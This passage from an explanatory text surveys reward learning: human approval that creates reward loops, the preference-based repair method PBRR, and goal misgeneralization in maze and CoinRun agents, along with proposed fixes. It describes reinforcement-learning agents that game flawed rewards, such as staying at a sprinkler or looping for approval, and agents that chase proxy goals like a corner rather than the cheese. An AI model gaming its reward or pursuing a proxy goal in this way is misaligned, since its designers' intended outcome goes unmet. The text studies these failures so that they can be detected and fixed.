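An expert who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about the reward than one who never does. Under the maximum-entropy model, someone with the distance-only reward would cross the carpet on about one trip in 21, while someone who cares about the carpet would almost never cross it. A hundred trips without a crossing would therefore be strong evidence against the distance-only reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that for two standard models of a noisy expert, including a maximum-entropy one, unlimited demonstrations determine the reward for all reachable moves, except for differences that don't affect the best policy in that environment, such as potential-based shaping.

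This precision depends on the noise model. Suppose the person cares only about distance but never makes a mistake. From a hundred trips without a carpet crossing, the algorithm would wrongly infer that the person dislikes the carpet. A robot that learned this reward would take the longer garden route when the door closed.

A better remedy is to observe the person when the door is closed. Skalse and colleagues cite earlier findings that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces the ambiguity. But someone still has to think of closing the door, just as Alice would have had to think of lava.

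### Trainers who praise too much

A person can also teach a robot by approving or disapproving of what it does. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, studied agents whose trainers pressed one key for reward, worth 1, and another for punishment, worth −1. They looked back at 27 people who had trained an agent to play Tetris and 19 who had trained a simulated car to climb out of a valley. Of the 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers were this generous even though their agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

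If an agent treats these key presses as an ordinary reward, a generous trainer can create *positive circuits*, loops that earn more than they lose, as in the bicycle experiment. Suppose the trainer gives 1 for each of the 19 steps on the way to a goal, and a total of 1 for a four-step loop. Reaching the goal earns 19 and ends the episode. Without discounting, looping earns more than that after 76 steps and can continue indefinitely. A larger reward at the goal only increases the number of steps before looping earns more.

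To test the idea, Knox and Stone fitted a model of each of the 19 car trainers' feedback and trained new agents on the predictions, in episodes of up to 400 steps. With a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible score, meaning the car did not reach the top in the final test episodes. At 0.99, 18 of the 19 led to that score. The agents still succeeded by the standard they trained on, since with every model they received more predicted approval per episode at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. Knox and Stone watched five of the agents trained without discounting, and all five went in circuits.

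The trainers in that experiment had taught agents that considered only immediate reward, and might have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 people each train an agent live in a 30-square maze, with one of five discount factors. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. The difference between 0 and 1 was far too large to be chance, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could have been chance. Some trainers adapted by punishing more, but 35 of the 42 resulting reward models still contained a loop with a positive total reward.

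A discount factor of 0 removes the problem because the agent takes whichever action the trainer would approve of most at that moment. However, the agent learns which steps to take without learning their purpose. If a robot's usual path to the kitchen closes, the trainer's approval of each step along that path doesn't help the robot find another. An agent that plans ahead could find a new path if its reward identifies the kitchen as the goal.

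Knox and Stone later found a way to keep some of that foresight. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, they made the task continue after the agent reached the goal, so it could keep earning reward. In the example above, over 300 steps the agent would earn 75 by looping and about 300 by making repeated trips to the goal. This change reduced the problem and in some cases solved it. But the problem returned, even in continuing tasks, when the agent updated its estimates more often for nearby states than for distant ones, which is likely in a large environment.

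### Repairing a written reward with comparisons

People can also compare two whole attempts and choose the better one. Learning a reward from scratch this way takes many comparisons, and it wastes what the designer already knows. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the written reward and learns a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

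The method, *preference-based reward repair* (PBRR), also needs a reference policy, such as a rough imitation of a few human demonstrations. It repeats these steps:

1. Train an agent on the current reward.
2. Record attempts by this agent and by the reference policy.
3. Ask which attempt is better in each pair, with one from each policy.
4. Fit $g$, a neural network, to all the answers so far, and return to the first step.

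The fit assumes that a person prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability $1/(1+e^{-(G_1-G_2)})$, where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the returns of the two attempts. Two extra terms limit the correction. The first pulls $g$ towards zero on both attempts if the written reward already ranks the pair correctly. The second pulls $g$ towards zero on only the better attempt if the written reward ranks the pair wrongly, so the correction mostly takes reward away from the worse one.

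In the kitchen example from the first section, the written reward scored scraping a cabinet 0.12 points higher than taking the wide route. Suppose the careful reference robot takes the wide route and people prefer that route 95% of the time. To match that rate, the correction has to subtract about 3.1 points from the scraping route. The comparison alone is not enough to tell whether people objected to the scraping or to something else about the route, so $g$ could end up penalizing that part of the kitchen even when the robot touches nothing.

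The researchers tested PBRR in four simulated environments with known flaws. The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons in each round.

| Environment | Flaw in the written reward | Resulting behaviour | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic policy | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns even with few infections | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts financial cost first | Poorer health for lower cost | 1,521 |
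| Highway merging | Rewards average speed | Self-driving cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Tomato watering | Pays for reaching a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | Agent stays at the sprinkler | 361 |

With nine training runs per method, PBRR significantly outperformed each of four other methods in at least one round in every environment except highway merging. No other method significantly outperformed PBRR in any round after the comparisons began. One round is a lenient standard, but from the second round on, PBRR's average was at least as high as every other method's in all four environments.

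A program that knew the true reward made all the comparisons. At one minute per comparison, a person would need about 208 hours for two rounds of the pandemic task. People's errors are also less predictable than the program's. In the tomato task, PBRR still worked with slightly noisier answers but did worse when the researchers doubled the noise setting, which lowers a 90% chance of a correct answer to 75%.

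### Why one correction method stayed in the same place

Residual reward modelling, one of the rival methods, also adds a learned correction to the written reward. However, it compares only attempts by its own current agent and fits the correction without the two extra terms. It performed poorly in the tomato task even after many comparisons.

In this grid task, the agent earns true reward for its first visit to each tomato. The written reward also includes a reward for being at the sprinkler, so the first agent heads there and passes three tomatoes on the way. The comparisons favour attempts that visit more of these three, so the correction raises the reward around them. The next agent goes to the same area, the next comparisons concern the same tomatoes, and the agent never explores those in the top half of the grid. No comparison includes an attempt that skips the sprinkler to water tomatoes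 elsewhere, so the data can't expose the main error.

PBRR's reference policy waters three different tomatoes. Its attempts beat those of the sprinkler agent, and the correction lowers the reward at the sprinkler. But the reference policy isn't enough by itself. When the researchers removed the two extra terms, the correction raised the reward for everything the reference policy did, and the agent copied that policy without looking for the remaining tomatoes.

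A rival method that learned its whole reward from comparisons failed in another way. Visiting more tomato squares was always better in the 1,800 comparisons it received, so it learned to reward every visit, and the agent stayed on a single tomato. Knox and Stone found similar positive circuits, but this one arose because the comparisons were consistent with rewarding either every visit or only the first, not because a trainer was too generous.

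PBRR stops correcting the reward once the agent beats the reference policy, because the comparisons then agree with the reward, even if a third behaviour would be better than both. In the insulin task, training on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair eventually made the agent worse, probably because it found errors in the reward that the comparisons had not covered. The method also needs the designer's reward to be at least partly right. It failed to reach near-optimal performance when the researchers replaced the written reward in the tomato task with a random one.

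### Choosing what to ask people

Each kind of evidence can correct one mistake in a hand-written reward and introduce another.

| Evidence | Can correct | Can introduce | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The written reward and its training world | Misplaced confidence about new terrain | Avoidance of anything unfamiliar | Lavaland; no human designers |
| Demonstrated routes | Preferences the designer can't put into a formula | Arbitrary values off the route | Taxi data for prediction; proof for the ambiguity |
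| Approval of each step | The need to write a reward at all | Loops worth more than the goal | 19 recorded trainers, 42 live ones |
| Comparisons of attempts | Reward for behaviour people reject | Blame or credit for the wrong part of an attempt | Four simulations with artificial answers |

In theory, comparisons can reveal much more about a reward than demonstrations can. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons between fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every possible move, provided people's errors follow the assumed model exactly. The errors help because their frequency shows how much better one fragment is than another, whereas perfectly consistent answers would reveal only the order.

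That result assumes that people compare every possible pair of fragments, including ones no agent would produce on its own. In the house with the carpet, a trained robot and a careful reference robot would both use the open door, so comparing their attempts would reveal nothing about the carpet. A designer could instead show someone the carpet and garden routes and ask which is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect follow-up questions to the designer to be key. Their robot can choose these questions by asking about the red squares when its candidate rewards favor different routes.

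## Maze agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward

A correct reward can leave the goal ambiguous if some other goal would earn the same reward in every training situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated mouse in randomly generated mazes, where its only reward was 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. The reward is correct because the designer wants the mouse to reach the cheese. But the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training, so a mouse that went to the corner earned as much as one that looked for cheese.

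When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. This is *goal misgeneralization*, because the mouse could still navigate the mazes but went to the wrong place. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, it scored badly on the reward function.

The same thing happened in CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the coin was placed at random after training, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

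Both agents trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps. They learned from that variety to handle unfamiliar mazes and obstacles, but they couldn't tell from it whether the object or its position mattered.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when that goal doesn't perfectly match the right one in training. In another maze, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

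Langosco and colleagues also widened the region where the cheese could appear in training, from the corner square to a block up to 16 squares across. The mouse found randomly placed cheese more often as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This surprised them, because in a wider region the corner often has no cheese. The mouse may have kept relying on location because heading for the corner still gets it most of the way to the cheese, so it needs to look for the cheese only on the last few steps.

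### A yellow gem or a red line

In a second maze experiment, the goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the mouse could not rely on its position. The test mazes had a red line and a yellow gem instead. The mouse chose the gem in 89% of the mazes where it could reach the gem without crossing the line (n = 102). The training reward doesn't determine which choice is right, because the mouse never encountered a red line or a gem in training. The result counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer intended the mouse to seek lines.

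Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that lines were invisible to the agent about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time, because the game shrinks its picture to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent receives it. If the two objects disappear independently, an agent that picks at random among the objects it can see would choose the gem in about 65% of mazes. The preference for the gem is therefore probably real, but weaker than 89% suggests.

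Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the test with small mazes, pure colours and objects that stayed visible. A training run took about 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. The first 100 differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When the researchers made the line green instead of red, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

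The explanation seems to lie in how computers store colour. The agent receives each picture as three images, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line in either the red image or the green one. On a black background, a green line looks the same in the green image as the yellow line did in training, whereas the gem has a different shape. In the red image, the green line is missing and only the gem appears. An apparent preference for shape can therefore come from which colour channel the agent happened to learn from.

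To test this, they trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and gave each two choices, one between a red line and a green line, and one between a red line and a yellow gem. An agent's preference for the green line over the red one accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line, so the colour channel explains much, but not all, of the behaviour.

Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer could test one agent thoroughly and still not know the preferences of another agent trained the same way.

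### Inside a maze-solving network

Behaviour alone doesn't reveal how an agent represents the cheese or the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During its training, the cheese could be anywhere in the 5-by-5 block at the top right of the maze.

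The mazes have no loops, so in many of them the routes to the cheese and to the corner are the same until they split at a single *decision square*. In about 5,200 such mazes with the cheese outside the 5-by-5 block, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. By contrast, the networks trained with the cheese in a region one or two squares across did not pursue it outside that block.

Three distances helped predict the mouse's choice: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the walking and straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese. A statistical model using all three was right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The mouse was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these distances increased.

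An efficient mouse's decisions should depend on the walking distance to the cheese, but not on the straight-line distance through walls. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby helps to trigger the pursuit. The evidence for this is thin, because the model still predicts the mouse's behavior correctly in 81.7% of mazes without the straight-line distance, and that distance had no measurable effect in some of the other networks.

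Mini and colleagues then examined the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from the image to an action. About halfway through, the network produces 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers, called channels. They inspected these visually and found 11 whose high values follow the cheese around the maze. If the rest of the network uses these channels to locate the cheese, changing them should change where the mouse goes.

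In one experiment, Mini and colleagues replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from a different maze. In another, they set a single number in one channel to 5.5, as if there were cheese at the corresponding spot. They also computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. They computed a similar "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with a version in which an open path reached farther into the corner.

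| Change to the activations | Effect on the mouse |
| --- | --- |
| 11 channels from a maze with cheese in the same place | Preferred move at the decision square changed in 11% of cases |
| 11 channels from a maze with cheese elsewhere | Preferred move changed in 40% of cases |
| One number set to 5.5 | Often went to the chosen spot and ignored the real cheese |
| Cheese vector subtracted | Much less likely to turn towards the cheese |
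| Cheese vector added | No effect on turning towards the cheese |
| Top-right vector added | More likely to head for the corner |
| Top-right vector subtracted | No less likely to head for the corner |

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the context determines which one. It steers the mouse to the cheese in some mazes and towards the corner in others, and the choice is partly predictable. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, the mouse showed both effects.

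The edits gave only partial control over the mouse. They worked less well for places far from the route to the corner, and moving the real cheese steered the mouse better than any edit did, so other parts of the network must also carry information about the cheese. "Going to the corner" is also only approximate, because in some mazes the mouse stopped short of the corner, and in others it went to neither the corner nor the cheese.

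### A habit, a blind spot or a goal

Describing the agent's behavior in terms of goals may be an overstatement. The agent might have learned only a habit of moving in a certain direction, or it might have failed to notice the cheese.

A mouse that followed a simple habit, such as going up or right whenever it could, would get stuck in dead ends, and each new maze has a different route. The network also has no memory and chooses each move from the current picture, so it can't be replaying a memorised sequence.

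The habit explanation fits CoinRun much better. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable to test whether the agent was aiming for the wall or just moving right. The agent went through the wall and kept moving right all 114 times it reached it.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a script that always moved right and jumped at random. The script collected 55.50% of randomly placed coins and the trained agent 59.13%. The agent probably collected most of its coins just because they were in its way, and avoiding monsters and pits could explain the small difference. Saying that the agent moves right and stays alive describes it about as well as any statement about its goals.

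Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal test that compares how likely a path is under two models. In the first, an agent heads for some target square with occasional random moves. In the second, a simple device reacts only to what is directly in front of it. Paths that lead to the goal's old location were about $e^{30-14.1}$, or 8 million, times more likely under the first model. Paths that imitate a confused agent fitted the second model better, and the test gave the first model a probability of only about 7%. A program generated all these paths to imitate different kinds of agent, so the experiment shows that the test can tell such paths apart but doesn't show whether the trained mouse passes it.

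The blind-spot explanation also fits CoinRun better than the maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and then made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward barely changed. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues had found that the part of their network that predicts future reward gave much higher predictions at the end of a level than elsewhere, and that a visible coin made no clear difference. These results don't distinguish an agent that can't recognise the coin from one that recognises it and ignores it.

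In the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, the 11 channels follow the cheese even when it is far from the corner. The network therefore detects the cheese, though later layers may make little use of this information. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. This edit seems to change what the network perceives, so its effect isn't direct evidence of a separate desire for cheese that someone could turn down. The network had also seen cheese in many squares, so its ability to detect cheese doesn't settle whether a mouse trained with cheese in only one square can recognise it anywhere else.

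### More varied training

The simplest remedy is to include training situations where the two goals require different actions. Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, and the agent missed far fewer coins in the test. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20% of the level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

Short training episodes can also lead an agent to learn the wrong goal. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues designed, the agent earns 1 for each apple and loses 1 when a monster catches it. Shields protect it but earn nothing. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around. When they played for 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced the period after the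 monsters were gone, and they collected apples as they should.

In each case, the designers knew which feature to vary. A designer who didn't know this could add thousands of new wall layouts and still leave the cheese in the same place.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model to identify the missing variation. They paused the mouse's training after two thirds of its 75 million steps and showed GPT-4 Turbo some of its attempts. In 80% of queries, the model's response identified that seeking the cheese could not be distinguished from seeking its location. The model's proposed change was to move the cheese. They then used the model to compare pairs of attempts from mazes with cheese in random places, fitted a reward to these comparisons, and used that reward for the rest of the training in the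 original mazes.

The mouse did better in the test for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region and about the same for the other three. It did no better when the cheese was always in the corner square. This makes sense because rewards for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner still favour the same moves in those mazes, even if the new reward distinguishes them well in others.

### Asking which reward was meant

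Armstrong and colleagues let the agent explore the new levels before it commits to a goal. Their method, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE), works as follows in CoinRun:

1. The agent trains as usual, with the coin always at the right-hand end.
2. It explores 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without receiving any reward.
3. The algorithm compares these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training, and produces two candidate rewards. One turns out to be for reaching the end and the other for getting the coin.
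4. A person looks at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and picks the right one.
5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps in the new kind of level, using the chosen reward.

A "prudent" version skips the person and uses the average of the two candidates. The table shows the results on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Coins collected (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Script that always moves right | 55.50 |
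| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13 |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42 |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.70 |

Averaging candidate rewards works better here than it did for Alice's robot, which it sent over the red squares, because an agent can often reach both the coin and the end of the level. Armstrong and colleagues describe the best result as a more than fourfold improvement, a figure that compares the best agent's gain over the script (16.20 points) with the ordinary agent's (3.63 points). The best agent scores 12.57 points higher than the ordinary agent, but it still misses more than a quarter of the coins, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun challenge.

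The comparison also favours ACE, because its agents practised in the new kind of level and the ordinary agent did not. The algorithm is proprietary and the lead author works for the company Aligned AI, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Training on the levels with the most regret

Random training levels may include a few where the cheese is not in the corner, but too few to affect what the agent learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose choosing the levels by *regret*:

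$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Here θ is a level, such as one particular maze, and $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy π in it. Regret is the gap between this return and the best possible one in that level.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is in the corner in 99 out of 100 mazes. One policy always goes to the corner. Another looks for the cheese and finds it 98% of the time, wherever it is.

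| Policy | Return, cheese in corner | Return, cheese elsewhere | Average return | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Look for the cheese | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training to maximise average return favours the first policy, while training to minimise the largest regret favours the second. A policy that always reached the cheese would have an average return of 1, only 0.01 more than going to the corner, and training can easily miss a difference that small.

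Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Training that can stop within some margin of the best average return can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal if the share of levels where the goals call for different behavior is no larger than that margin. But a policy whose largest regret is within the same margin of the minimum can't fall short of the best return by more than that margin on any mix of the available levels.

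Choosing the levels with the lowest return would not work as well. If walls cut off the cheese completely, every policy gets a return of 0, so this method could keep selecting a maze from which the agent learns nothing. The regret in that maze is 0 because no policy could do better.

In practice, a program keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also adds slightly edited copies of these levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a corner maze where the cheese is usually at the top left. All the regret-based methods worked even when only 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, but ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal unless about 10% did. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule for other tasks.

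With exact regret values, ACCEL did very well at every share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But computing the exact values required a program that could solve each maze. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in a level minus its current average return there. If the agent has never done well in a level, the estimate is low even when the true regret is high. In a version of the keys-and-chests maze, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

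The method also needs access to levels in which the goals lead to different behavior. If the cheese is always in the corner and no edit can move it, the program has no such levels to select. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could create these levels, ACCEL sometimes prevented the problem even when the original training set contained none.

The reward must also be right in these rare levels. With a reward like Alice's, a program that selects high-regret levels could choose the lava levels and train the robot thoroughly on a mistaken reward.

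### A test in three dimensions

These mazes and CoinRun are small game worlds. The mouse sees its whole maze, whereas an indoor robot has to learn about a building from partial views. It is therefore uncertain how well the percentages of varied levels that worked in the games would carry over to robots.

In one case from Shah and colleagues, an agent must visit coloured spheres in a simulated three-dimensional world with obstacles. The correct order changes each episode, and the agent gains reward for visiting the correct next sphere and loses reward for visiting a wrong one. In training, a partner that knew the order was often present for part of the episode, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route.

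Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still followed it and did much worse than an agent that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as input, so it had the information to detect the mistake and start exploring. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a loss of capability. With the bad partner, the agent could still find its way around the obstacles.

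The agent was never rewarded for following its partner, but training included a separate task of predicting the partner's relative position. This may have encouraged the agent to rely on the partner, although the experiment doesn't test that. The agent's original developers suggest training with a wider range of partners, so that it learns to follow only partners worth following.
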